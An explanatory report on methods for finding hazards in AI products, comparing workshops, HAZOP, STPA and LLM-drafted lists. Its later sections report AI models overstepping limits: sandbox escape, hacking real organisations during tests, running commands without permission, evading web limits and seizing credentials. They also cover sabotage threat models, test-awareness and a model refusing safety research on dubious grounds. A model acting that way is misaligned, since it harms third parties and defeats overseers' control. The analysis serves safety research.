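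The control teams started with a blank page and wrote down whatever ideas they had, then grouped them and added more specific ones. Only the chatbot workshops included this free-form control. Govers and colleagues write that they dropped it from the kidney workshops because the structured methods had shown a clear advantage.

### How large the advantage was

The paper's appendix gives the figures behind that statement. Five raters who worked in law or AI engineering scored each item. The table shows the results for risks, with a range for the Futures Wheel because each ring has its own score.

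| Method | Chatbot risks | Plausibility (1 to 5) | Severity (1 to 5) | Novelty (1 to 3) | Kidney risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form | 67 | 3.72 | 3.34 | 1.79 | Not tested |
| Futures Wheel | 111 | 3.32 to 3.69 | 3.40 to 3.46 | 1.71 to 1.83 | 34 |
| Empathy Mapping | 78 | 4.03 | 3.61 | 1.90 | 54 |

For the chatbot, teams listed the most risks with the Futures Wheel, but those risks were no more plausible than the ones from free-form listing. Empathy Mapping had the best scores, and its list was only slightly longer than the free-form one. For the kidney system, Empathy Mapping produced more risks than the Futures Wheel, but they were less severe. Free-form listing did best on one measure, the novelty of the proposed remedies for the chatbot.

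The counts are hard to interpret. The appendix describes them as averages per workshop, but 111 risks, along with dozens of benefits and remedies, would be a lot for one team in an hour and three quarters. If they are totals, together they exceed the 176 risks from the six main chatbot workshops, so they must include the five earlier sessions in which Govers and colleagues designed an AI assistant. Free-form would then have had three sessions and each structured method four. Empathy Mapping would have produced about 20 risks per session, fewer than free-form's 22 or the Futures Wheel's 28.

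A more serious weakness is that each combination of product, method and AI help had only one team. The Futures Wheel team that discussed the chatbot without AI, for example, consisted of four people in one session. If one of them was unusually inventive, the method would seem more effective than it is. The statistical tests compare hundreds of ratings, but they can show only that one team's list differed from another's, not that the method caused the difference.

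The Futures Wheel also produced less plausible risks in its outer rings. For the chatbot, average plausibility fell from 3.69 in the first ring to 3.55 in the second and 3.32 in the third. The kidney teams' third ring averaged only 2.72, although it contained just six risks. Differences between teams are less likely to explain the drop, because the rings compared come from the same teams' wheels. A team with little time could reasonably stop after two rings.

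### What AI help added

Half of the teams could use a language model beside their shared whiteboard. On request, it gave hints, proposed or refined items, grouped notes and looked up real incidents. People in the earlier sessions had used a version that offered ideas every few minutes, and found it intrusive. Most teams used the final version when they ran out of ideas or time, and fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from it.

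| Items | Chatbot, no AI | Chatbot, with AI | Kidney system, no AI | Kidney system, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 29 | 68 | 27 | 33 |
| Risks | 80 | 96 | 42 | 46 |
| Remedies | 54 | 78 | 29 | 59 |
| Total | 163 | 242 | 98 | 138 |

Govers and colleagues report that AI help produced 48% more items for the chatbot and 22% more for the kidney system. The first figure matches the totals, but the kidney totals show a 41% increase, and 22% is the increase in benefits alone. The increase in risks, which is what matters for a hazard list, was 20% for the chatbot and only 10%, or four risks, for the kidney system. The kidney teams with AI had 14 members in total, compared with 11 in the teams without it, which could easily account for the four extra risks.

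Raters found the chatbot risks from teams with AI more plausible, more probable and more severe, but not more novel. For the kidney system, the risks improved significantly only in how specific they were to the product. The raters were not transplant doctors, so their scores for that system deserve less weight. Govers and colleagues noticed that the risks people came up with themselves were more often about society and the long term, while the AI's were mostly about what the model could do.

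### Whether the added confidence was earned

After the chatbot workshops, members of the teams with AI felt less anxious and more in control. They rated their confidence in carrying out a risk assessment at 3.80 out of 5, compared with 3.03 in the other teams. They were also more comfortable using the chatbot or recommending it to a friend or relative (2.74 compared with 1.97). None of these measures changed significantly for the kidney system.

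These teams' confidence in carrying out an assessment has some basis, since they listed more risks and raters scored them higher. But nobody compared the lists with known harms from companion chatbots, so the teams couldn't tell how much they had missed. One participant also said that under time pressure the group became "less critical of what the tool said".

The greater comfort with the product is harder to justify. The chatbot was no safer than before, because the remedies existed only on sticky notes, and the teams with AI had just listed more risks, with higher severity scores. One possible explanation is that the AI more than doubled the number of benefits, so these teams spent more of the session on reasons to like the product. Another is that a longer search for risks made them more optimistic, as Jørgensen found with software developers. Still, their score of 2.74 is below the middle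 of the scale, so these participants were less reluctant than the others but hardly enthusiastic. A company could avoid part of this problem by asking only for risks and discussing benefits in another meeting.

### Giving the same people more than one method

An experiment can separate the effect of a method from differences between people by having everyone use every method. *AI LEGO* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) did this with 18 practitioners in six teams. In each team, an AI developer drafted plans for three products, and a product manager and a designer then separately looked for harmful design choices in each plan. The products came from real AI incidents, with the names removed.

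For one product, the reviewers used a shared document containing Harm Modeling, Microsoft's general guide to thinking about harm, and found an average of 1.9 problems each. For another, they used a plan with a short checklist for each stage of development and found 3.7. With both the plan and simulated stakeholders, they found 5.6. Two raters who did not know which method had produced each problem judged the extra ones more likely to occur, but not more severe.

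One of the checklist's questions, for the testing stage, is what would count as success for the AI. The shop's developers might answer that the agent should rarely pay a refund in error. A designer could then point out that an agent that refuses every refund request would meet that standard.

This experiment is better evidence than the workshops on the chatbot and the kidney system, but it addresses a narrower question. Even the weakest condition included a harm guide, so the experiment compared two kinds of structure. The staged format also changed the plans, and reviewers complained of unclear jargon and inconsistent structure in the ordinary documents, so part of the gain may have come from a better description of the product. The people who listed problems were also not the developers.

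*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) came closer to asking AI developers an open question. In its experiment, 42 people at Google, half of them software engineers, spent ten minutes listing possible harms from an e-mail summariser without help. They then used an aid on a second product and listed harms from a third without help. For 14 people, the aid was a written guide that combined Harm Modeling with 20 categories of harm. Their second unaided list was on average 0.14 harms shorter than their first. For people who had used one of two tools built on a language model, the second unaided list was on average 2.42 or 3.00 harms longer, depending on the tool.

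The guide led more people to consider high-stakes uses and people whom the product affects indirectly, so the lists may have changed without becoming longer. The experiment measured what people remembered from the guide, not how many more harms they could list while using it. Wang and colleagues also suspect that the guide tired some participants.

*Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (2020) had warned that even well-researched checklists miss harms because they are too general. The two experiments are consistent with this. The general guide did little to lengthen people's lists, while Wu and colleagues' checklist, which was tied to the stages of a particular plan, did much better than a general guide.

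The first unaided lists at Google are also the best available evidence of how people who build AI products answer an open question. Most participants started from failures, such as a wrong summary or an invented fact. Fewer thought about who would use the product and how, or about harm from a summariser that works perfectly, such as students using it to cheat. The shop's invented first list of nine items also leans towards failures.

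Neither experiment shows that a longer list contains more serious hazards. At Google, the raters barely agreed about severity or likelihood (kappas of 0.09 and 0.14). One participant suggested that a wrong summary could damage a journalist's reputation, and three raters scored the likelihood of this at 1, 3 and 4 on a four-point scale. Such low agreement could easily hide a real difference in importance between two lists.

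### Safety engineering inside AI companies

Several researchers have asked practitioners about formal hazard analysis without testing what it finds. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewees' usual methods included free-form brainstorming and structured questions written in-house. The interviewer spent about five minutes introducing each of two formal methods, FMEA and STPA, and asked how these might apply.

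The 30 practitioners, only two of whom were engineers, liked having ordered steps. They thought FMEA did not adequately cover how people use a system, and they valued STPA for starting with stakeholders and losses. But they found it hard to divide a machine-learning model into functions or to draw its control structure, and they doubted either method would suit a model without a defined use. They wanted concrete evidence that STPA worked before trying it. First impressions after five minutes can show whether a method appeals to people but not whether it would help them find more hazards.

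The interviews by Martelaro and colleagues, also from 2022, show how rarely AI teams used such methods. Only one of their eight interviewees described a formal process that the company tracked, and that process was hard to keep in step with development. Another had devised a new hazard analysis method. The company liked the thinking behind it but found it too complicated for the team's schedule. A consultant described a client that had trouble training its staff in STPA.

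For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who build AI agents. Each developer filled in a bow-tie diagram, which has one risk in the middle, its causes on one side and its consequences on the other, with safeguards against each. For the shop, "the agent refunds an order twice" could go in the middle, with a slow payment confirmation as a cause. A bow-tie helps a team find gaps in its safeguards against a risk, but only after the team has identified that risk.

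The developers mostly noticed risks close to the product. Nineteen raised inaccurate models, ten raised attacks on or damage to the systems that agents use, and eight raised agents that break their own rules. They paid less attention to job losses and users' privacy, and gave priority to whatever threatened performance, adoption or clients' needs. They chose topics from prepared lists of principles and risks, so these numbers don't show what they would have said unprompted. The catalogue behind those lists did not fully cover three of their concerns: agents that break their own rules, and errors and delays that build up over many steps. People who build agents can evidently add to a published taxonomy.

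### The missing test

Searches of AI preprints found no experiment with AI developers that compares HAZOP, STPA or a pre-mortem with an open-ended question, though one may exist in another field's literature or inside a company. Researchers have shown interest in the subject. *Making Responsible AI the Norm rather than the Exception* (2021) recommended pre-mortems for AI projects, and *From Silos to Systems* (2024) noted that there was little empirical work on system-level hazard analysis for AI.

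*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* recommends that AI companies without a structured method run a small trial of STPA, in which one or two people analyse a single threat. This would show how much effort STPA takes. To learn what STPA adds, the company would also need other employees to spend the same number of hours answering an open question about the same threat.

A proper experiment would need many more people. Suppose the number of risks a team lists has a standard deviation of 8 within each method, and HAZOP adds 5 risks to the average list. If each team used only one method, researchers would need about 80 teams in total for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If every team used both methods, on different products and in varying order, about 20 teams might be enough, and a large AI company has that many. This assumes that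 teams with long lists under one method also tend to have long lists under the other (a correlation of 0.5).

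## Using a language model to generate or check hazards

A company that cannot spare a second team for the same product can give part of the work to a language model. The model can write a first list, fill in the cells of a HAZOP or STPA table, or look for gaps in a list people have written.

| Use | What the shop gives the model | Request | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| First list | A description of the agent | List what could go wrong | The team looks no further than the model's list |
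| Filling cells | The diagram and the guide words | For "refund order, part of", give deviations, causes and safeguards | Entries that sound right but misdescribe the system |
| Gap check | The diagram and the team's own list | Name missing hazards and where in the diagram each arises | The team dismisses good suggestions, or accepts bad ones |

Language models tend to give generic answers to open-ended questions about hazards. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026) reports that a model asked for "AI risks" often defaults to privacy or bias.

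A structured method suits a model better than an open-ended question because it divides the work into small tasks and leaves a record that people can check. If the model writes in a cell that the agent pays $390 as two refunds of $195, a developer can look up how the refund limit works and accept or reject the entry in a minute. An entry such as "the agent may cause financial harm" is too vague to check. Developers can also see which cells the model left empty.

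A model that filled in all 44 of the shop's HAZOP cells would still miss the insult, as the human team did, because the diagram omits the agent's replies. The organiser should therefore ask what the diagram omits before asking for entries.

### Simulated stakeholders

Zhou and colleagues built a tool in which a language model plays many people. It starts with five roles: developer, designer, decision-maker, user and regulator. In each role, the model names other people the product affects. The tool merges near-duplicates and repeats this step until no new roles appear or it reaches a set limit. The simulated stakeholders then list risks, and each receives the risks of its neighbours in a "small-world" network, which has tight clusters and a few links between them. The tool then ranks the risks by the network position of the stakeholders who raised them. One ranking favours stakeholders who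 connect separate clusters, such as a parent or a pharmacist in the case of a companion chatbot.

The researchers compared the output with 244 risks that 45 AI practitioners had listed for such a chatbot. Only 108 of these (44%) matched any machine-generated risk. A match with any version of the tool or with either of two simpler methods counted, so a single machine list would probably have covered less. But the researchers checked only the five most similar machine risks for each practitioner's risk, so they may have missed some matches. They do not name the language model or report how many of its risks were false or trivial.

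The practitioners' risks came from eight workshops that Zhou and colleagues describe as starting from a "blank slate", meaning that the organisers supplied no risks. The teams could still have a structured method or AI help. The eight were among the 11 workshops that Govers and colleagues held on the chatbot, counting the early design sessions. Only three of the 11 were free-form and six had a language model available, so any eight must include at least five with a structured method and at least three with AI help. A list made without AI help might have matched the machine's even less.

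Raters scored the risks for novelty, and Zhou and colleagues converted the scores to a five-point scale. The best version of the tool scored 3.48, compared with 2.32 for a single prompt and 2.98 for simulated stakeholders without the network. Most of the improvement seems to come from adding roles. With only the five original roles, the same network and ranking scored 2.36, while a random network with the full set of roles scored 3.22. The shop could get much of this benefit by repeatedly asking a model who else the agent affects.

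The novelty scores seem to cover only machine-generated risks that matched a practitioner's. This is a serious limitation, because a good idea that no practitioner had would have earned the tool no credit. Some of the high scores are also generous. The top score went to unhealthy reliance on the chatbot, although the paper says earlier research had documented this harm.

### Starting people off with a machine's list

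In a second experiment, 40 young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, worked in 11 teams of three or four. Six teams read a report of risks generated by the tool, and five read a report with the same number of risks identified by practitioners. All the teams then used the Futures Wheel to list risks of their own.

| Average risks per team | Machine's list (six teams) | Practitioners' list (five teams) |
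|---|---|---|
| First ring | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second ring | 8.7 | 5.2 |
| Third ring | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| Total | 21.1 | 15.6 |

The whole difference comes from second- and third-order consequences. These can matter a lot, but in the workshops by Govers and colleagues, the outer rings contained the least plausible chatbot risks. Zhou and colleagues compared the number and type of risks in this experiment but not how plausible they were. They report no significance test, and there were so few teams that one or two unusually productive ones could account for much of the difference.

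The two reports differed in style as well as origin. The practitioners' report had terse entries such as "Possibilities of scams", while the machine-generated report had full sentences such as "The chatbot might miss signs that a user is in danger or crisis." A better-written list from people might have worked equally well. Every team also started from a list, so the experiment cannot show whether reading one is better than starting without one.

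### Tools that suggest harms to developers

Earlier tools used one model as a single expert. AHA! (2023) generated examples of harms from a description of an AI system. Farsight (2024), the tool from the experiment at Google, showed developers a tree of affected people and possible harms while they wrote prompts. Zhou and colleagues criticise both for tending to produce plausible but generic risks. Models have improved since these tools were built, so that criticism may apply less now.

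Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, gave the task more structure. They had GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that is also now outdated, take on six roles with attitudes to AI ranging from alarmed to enthusiastic. In each role, it worked through the Futures Wheel for four products: a companion chatbot, a talking toy, an avatar of a dead relative and an imagined app for arranging assisted death. The model produced an average of 86 to 110 consequences per product, and 27 to 47 risks remained after the researchers' software removed benefits and duplicates. Human experts working without AI listed 7 to 17 risks per product. Raters considered the experts' risks less novel but more likely and more severe.

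Seven senior specialists then reviewed 85 of the risks the model had generated for the toy, the avatar and the app. They found the lists broad, and some of the risks were new to them. But they set others aside as vague, implausible or true of any AI product. One specialist said data breaches, for example, applied to "anything with AI".

The specialists also added 19 risks that the model had missed. One was that a child might tell the toy that someone is hurting them, and no adult would ever find out. A company that skipped the human review would have missed this risk, which is more specific and easier to act on than most of the model's. Even if all 85 of the model's risks had been sound, they would have made up only 82% of the combined list.

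### Models that carry out HAZOP and STPA

*Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (2025) describes an early attempt, from 2023, to apply STPA with language models to automatic emergency braking and electricity demand management. The researchers tried several ways of dividing the work between the model and human experts.

Later results vary widely. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites one study in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions ChatGPT-4 wrote, and another in which 64% of a model's answers contained something useful. The HAZOP test in which 19% to 37% of scenarios were valid used four leading models. At those rates, a reviewer has to reject roughly two to four scenarios for each valid one. ChatGPT-4 is long outdated, and current models may do considerably better on all of these tasks.

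Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) are more positive in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*. They built a free tool that uses language models to complete parts of an STPA, and they report high accuracy in tests on analyses by engineers and researchers. Completing an analysis that people have set up is probably easier than starting one, because the losses, hazards and controllers are already listed.

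These figures measure how much of a model's output was usable, not what share of the hazards experts identified it also found. A model could fill in every cell correctly and still omit a hazard that later causes an accident.

Models can already produce a study that looks complete. In *ChemE-as-Code* (2026), AI agents drafted a HAZOP for an ammonia plant with 16 sections, 67 deviations and 72 scenarios. Applying the seven core guide words once to each section would give 112 combinations, so the agents left many out. Human leaders also leave out meaningless combinations, but they can explain their choices to the team. The shop should have a model return every combination, with a reason for each one it considers meaningless.

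The ammonia study also contains 104 risk ratings, but 59 of them are "high" or "very high", so they give engineers little help in deciding where to begin. *ChemE-as-Code* marks every HAZOP entry as an agent's proposal and says that no human team has met to review the study. Such status labels need checking, because a reviewer found that the same plant's equipment datasheets had been marked as final to get them past a check, against the project's own rules.

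### How a draft can narrow people's search

Siddique argues that the main danger of a machine's draft is that it narrows what people consider. Reviewers adopt its categories. They spend their time checking its entries because that task has a clear end, unlike searching for missing hazards. They may doubt a hazard that the model did not list. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may allow less time for the whole analysis.

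In Siddique's model, these effects multiply. Suppose a developer working alone would find 50% of the shop's hazards and a language model would find 40%. If they work separately and their omissions are unrelated, together they find 70%. Now suppose the developer starts from the language model's draft. The draft's categories multiply the share of hazards the developer finds independently by 0.8, checking its entries multiplies it by 0.6, and self-doubt multiplies it by 0.9. The developer would then find only about 22% of the hazards independently, and the combined list would cover 53%, barely more than the 50% the developer would find alone.

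The percentages in this example are invented. Siddique's paper is theoretical, and its figure of 60% to 70% of reviewers' effort going to checking is an estimate rather than a measurement. A field experiment with 758 consultants, which Siddique cites, supports the paper indirectly. Consultants with AI help did 19 percentage points worse on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. The experiment by Zhou and colleagues doesn't clearly count against Siddique. Teams that read a machine's list went on to find more risks than the other teams, but the other teams had also read a list, so both groups could have suffered from the same narrowing.

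The gap check avoids most of the problem because the developers write their own list before the model suggests additions. Siddique expects self-doubt to remain a risk at that stage, but the model's output cannot set the categories or take up the time for the first search. Participants in the workshops by Govers and colleagues also preferred to start with their own ideas. One participant noticed that the team became less critical of the AI under time pressure, so the gap check should not be held in the last ten minutes of a meeting.

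The model's output should also be short. Carlucci and colleagues found their 250 machine-drafted loss scenarios too detailed to use. If six people at the shop each spent three minutes on each of 250 items, that would take 75 person-hours, compared with 48 for the whole HAZOP. The organiser could ask for the ten most serious omissions and request more only if several of them are real.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of AI weakens the mental abilities people need to oversee it. This is a position paper and doesn't test hazard analysis. Still, it gives the shop another reason to keep writing its own first list, because developers who only correct a model's list get little practice at noticing what is missing.

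### Omissions that models share

Asking several models does not necessarily fill the gaps. Fröhling and colleagues ran the same task on GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3, which came from two companies, and all three almost entirely left out environmental effects. Repeating the task did not solve this either, as the number of distinct risks and benefits from GPT-4.1 mini stopped growing after about 20 runs. The two specialists who reviewed the toy did raise the electronic waste it would create. A second model therefore doesn't count as an independent team, even if another company made it. Newer models may have different gaps, but agreement between them would not show that a list is complete.

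Models also lack facts that nobody has given them. A model simulating a warehouse worker might suggest that staff could record a return wrongly, but it would not have the information that this warehouse scans parcels instead of items. Fröhling et al. and Zhou et al. gave their models only descriptions of the products. An agent that could read the shop's code and return records might well find out how the scanner works.

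The shop can find out by running the hidden-incident test suggested for human analysts, using a fault it has already fixed. It should choose a fault it never made public, since a model may have learned about well-known incidents during training.

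## What AI developers' own risk assessments contain

Outsiders can try a rough version of the hidden-incident test on AI companies. Several companies publish their risk assessments, and Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed incidents in 2026, so readers can check whether the earlier assessments anticipated them.

A safety framework sets out which risks a company watches and what it will do about them. A system card describes the tests a model went through before release. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which assess all of its models and safeguards together.

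### How companies say they look for hazards

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) reported that the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI mentioned workshops with experts, internal discussions and forecasting, but no systematic method. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) give more detail.

| Approach | Anthropic | OpenAI |
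|---|---|---|
| Open expert discussion | Often informal reasoning about which threats are both likely and very damaging | Advice from its own researchers, academics, industry bodies and governments |
| Threat modelling | Four priority threats, with eight pathways for one of them | Scenarios for cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control |
| Red-teaming | Rewards for outsiders who find ways past its safeguards, and an AI auditor that invents test scenarios | Tests by human experts, alongside standard evaluations |
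| Named structured method, such as HAZOP or STPA | None in its criteria for choosing threats | "Structured processes", but none by name |

In threat modelling, a team starts from a feared outcome and works out how it could come about. One of the four threats Anthropic considers is sabotage, in which a model misuses its access inside an organisation and so makes a later catastrophe more likely. The pathways include a model deliberately doing poor safety research, hiding weaknesses in code or corrupting the training data of its successors. This approach covers sabotage in detail, but it can't cover an outcome that nobody chose to study.

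OpenAI's section on identifying risks lists the groups the company consults but omits what it asks them, how long they spend on the question and which of their suggestions it drops. Readers therefore can't tell whether the "structured processes" are closer to a HAZOP or to a discussion that follows an agenda.

OpenAI says that more than 100 outside testers, who spoke 45 languages between them, red-teamed its GPT-4o model before release. The claim is in a report the company submitted under a G7 transparency scheme, and the report appears in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. GPT-4o is now old, and the number of testers doesn't show how many hazards they found that the company had not already listed.

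Anthropic's report also describes a hazard much like the tired employee that the shop's developers left off their first list. An employee has to approve certain commands before the company's coding agent runs them. Anthropic considers this check weak, because reviewers so rarely see anything malicious that they stop being careful, and most users let the agent make code changes without asking. Anthropic acknowledges this in an appendix about monitoring, so a reader who looked only at the main list of threats would miss it.

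The same report shows that the company's own search had gaps. An evaluation not designed to test the model's alignment revealed mildly worrying behaviour that Anthropic would not have predicted from its main alignment tests. The UK's AI Security Institute noticed that an earlier model sometimes refused to help with safety research for dubious reasons, a pattern Anthropic had missed. These findings are a good argument for having a second team look for hazards.

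Outsiders still have to take most of the content of these assessments on trust. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI welcomes risk reports for their transparency but notes that they rest largely on self-reporting. Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, to request outside reviews of these reports, according to the version history of its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026). A reviewer would learn most by listing hazards before reading the company's list.

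### What regulators and researchers ask for

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out a structured process in which signatories compile a broad list of risks, narrow it to the systemic ones and write scenarios for those. The Code also names four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI wrote its framework partly to comply with the Code and uses the same four categories, so readers can't tell what OpenAI's own search for risks added.

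California's SB 53 focuses on disclosure, requiring developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Neither SB 53 nor the Code prescribes a method for finding hazards.

Bengio and colleagues list seven practices for identifying AI risks: bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws), expert consultation, forecasting, risk taxonomies, scenario planning, threat modelling and fishbone diagrams, which trace an event back to its possible causes. They put red-teaming and STPA under the next stage, risk analysis, and do not list HAZOP at all, although they say their lists are only examples. Placing STPA there is defensible because it is better at finding the causes of hazards than at producing the first short list of them. But none of the seven practices takes a company through its own system part by part.

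Ziosi and colleagues argue in their review that company frameworks concentrate on a model's capabilities (what it can do) and propensities (what it tends to do). Companies give less systematic attention to what they connect the model to and where they use it. This matters for hazards like the shop's split refund, which depends on the agent's access to the payment system and not on any remarkable ability.

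Ziosi and colleagues also want companies to keep a risk register that records how they identified each risk, what they assumed and what they later changed. If the entries were dated, an outsider could check whether a hazard was listed before an incident or added afterwards.

### Why companies concentrate on a few severe risks

Anthropic says it keeps its list short because it thinks that studying a few risks closely will produce more robust safeguards, some of which will also help against other dangers, and that analysing many more would spread its staff too thin. It prioritises threats that are both highly damaging and likely, and in which AI clearly adds to existing dangers. It also gives more priority to threats that would come with little warning, and less to attacks that have been rare in the past unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change that. Other teams and policies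 deal with lesser harms.

Bengio and colleagues object that company frameworks give less emphasis to some prominent harms, such as unlawful surveillance and sexual images made without the subject's consent. These harms already happen, while some of the catastrophes on the companies' lists may never occur. A company could justify spending more on catastrophes because a single one might outweigh all the other harms, but that isn't a reason to leave those harms out of the search.

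Both sides have a point, because they are talking about different steps. Choosing a few hazards for close study is sensible once a team has a long list. Anthropic's criteria are meant for that choice, and a team can't use them to find a threat that nobody has suggested. Since new kinds of accident have no precedent, the test against history also carries the danger that NOPSEMA warns about, that a team will drop a hazard because it seems unlikely.

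Companies may well have longer, private lists of risks. They could publish a line on each risk they set aside, explaining why. Some entries might help attackers, but Anthropic already withholds one appendix of its report for public safety and could withhold those entries too.

### Smaller developers

Some smaller companies publish frameworks too. Bengio and colleagues' comparison includes Cohere, which sells models to businesses. Cohere's framework covers harm in ordinary use, such as discriminatory decisions and insecure code, as well as malicious use. That is closer to what the shop needs than a study of biological weapons. The frameworks of Naver, a South Korean internet company, and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, are more like those of the largest developers, covering misuse and loss of control.

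Most models have at most a model card. *RiskRAG* (Rao and colleagues, 2025), a study of how developers report risks, found that only 14% of model cards mentioned any risks, and that 96% of those had copied the text from a small set of other cards. At those rates, only about six in 1,000 cards would mention risks in original text.

Copying an existing model's risk text is sometimes reasonable, because a slightly adapted model probably keeps most of the original's risks. But the copied text can't cover what the developer changed, and it isn't evidence that anyone looked for new hazards.

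The shop should therefore use its supplier's documents as prompts but still make its own list of hazards. Anthropic wrote in its February report that its model was at times too eager and took risky actions without asking permission. Someone at the shop could apply that to the approval step by asking what the agent would do if the employee took two days to answer.

### Checking the lists against incidents

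Checking an incident against a company's earlier documents can show that the company had thought of that kind of hazard, though it may have done nothing about it. A hazard missing from those documents may still be on a private list. The check also covers only incidents that a company noticed and disclosed, so it can't measure what share of hazards the company had thought of.

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Chan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* that the company found the incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A later review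 counted four incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four happened in tests built by the same partner, and that the instructions had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access.

The February report probably came before the July incidents, since some of the models involved, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, are newer than any it covers. None of its eight sabotage pathways concerns a test that people have connected to the internet by mistake. The report does discuss a closely related problem, that a model might recognise a test and behave differently, which Anthropic called the biggest challenge for its alignment tests. Roughly the reverse happened in the July incidents, when models treated real systems as part of a test. A HAZOP team that applied "reverse" to "the model recognises a test" might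 have thought of this, although that is easy to say in hindsight.

The company's February report also describes a relevant safeguard, which automatically checks that parts of its network that should not exchange traffic cannot do so. But the faulty environments came from a partner. A control diagram that included the partner would have given the team a reason to ask who checks the connection there.

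Whether Anthropic's earlier documents named the hazard depends on how broadly one describes it. In April, Anthropic published a system card for another model, Claude Mythos Preview. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) reports that researchers testing the model told it to try to escape from a restricted environment, and that it succeeded and reached the internet. The general hazard of a model reaching the internet during a test was therefore on record three months before the July disclosure. Engineers would have needed a more specific description to know what to check, and the possibility that a partner might leave the test online by mistake was apparently not on record.

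The open connection only partly explains the incidents. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 still took offensive actions after researchers edited one record to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, even though it acknowledged that real harm was more likely. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. A complete list would have needed separate entries for the connection and for a model that carries on despite signs that its targets are real.

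The February report does better on a second group of incidents. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude ran commands on a server without permission, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached restricted data or got round limits on its web access. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. The company had already named this kind of hazard in February, when it reported that its model sent unauthorised e-mails to complete tasks and was aggressive in acquiring login credentials.

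Anthropic had also judged that such overeagerness was unlikely to contribute to any of its sabotage pathways. The October cases don't contradict this, since Anthropic found that they had minimal real-world impact. But Anthropic also wrote in the February report that staff are less likely to investigate failures that are rare and have no clear path to catastrophe. Nobody has shown that this delayed the discovery of the October cases. Still, if a company ranks hazards only by their potential for catastrophe, a hazard that mainly harms a website's owner will get less attention, even after someone has written it down.

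OpenAI's framework is easier to match in this comparison because its categories are so broad. In July, the company disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing. The framework, published two months earlier, lists loss of control, which includes a model evading its developer's controls. The incident fits that category, but so would almost any serious misbehaviour by a model.

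The framework's risk process applies to models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", to models in internal use. Under OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework*, from 2025, a model needs safeguards during development only if it reaches the highest capability level, "Critical". OpenAI had identified the danger, but these rules mainly covered models in use, and the incident happened in a test.

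OpenAI changed its emphasis after the incident. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* put securing research environments first among the safeguards the company was strengthening. In late September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed making structured safety documents a condition for continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, though the company said it was still working towards full safety cases.

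By then, a research model had gained limited internet access in another incident, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. The company had named the security of research environments as a problem a month before the pause, so a better list of hazards would probably not have helped much. Like the game developers who found faults in their plans but didn't change them, OpenAI needed to change the system. It now runs its most advanced training without live internet access, which also protects against escape routes that nobody has listed, as long as someone checks that the connection is off.

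## Combining the methods and deciding when to stop

An open question, a role-play and a HAZOP miss different hazards, so a company that wants good coverage needs more than one method. It also has to decide what order to use them in, merge the results and judge when the list of hazards is long enough.

### A week's schedule for the shop

The shop could fit a full assessment of its refund agent into one week. The hours are illustrative.

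| Day | Step | Who takes part | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday before | Drawing and checking the diagram | Facilitator (4 hours), payments engineer and former clerk (2 each) | 8 |
| Monday | Silent listing, 30 minutes | Five developers, the employee who approves refunds, the former clerk | 3.5 |
| Monday | Pre-mortem, 1 hour | The same seven and the facilitator | 8 |
| Tuesday and Wednesday | HAZOP, 8 hours | Six people, including the facilitator and a scribe | 48 |
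| Thursday | Role-playing by outside critics, 2 hours | A fraud investigator, a consumer adviser, two customers, the facilitator, and a developer to answer questions | 12 |
| Friday | Merging, 5 hours | Two colleagues from outside the team | 10 |
| Friday | Gap check, 1 hour | Monday's seven and the facilitator | 8 |

The total is about 98 person-hours, half of them for the HAZOP. In the gap check, the team accepts or rejects the ten most serious omissions suggested by a language model. Team members then add anything else they thought of during the week.

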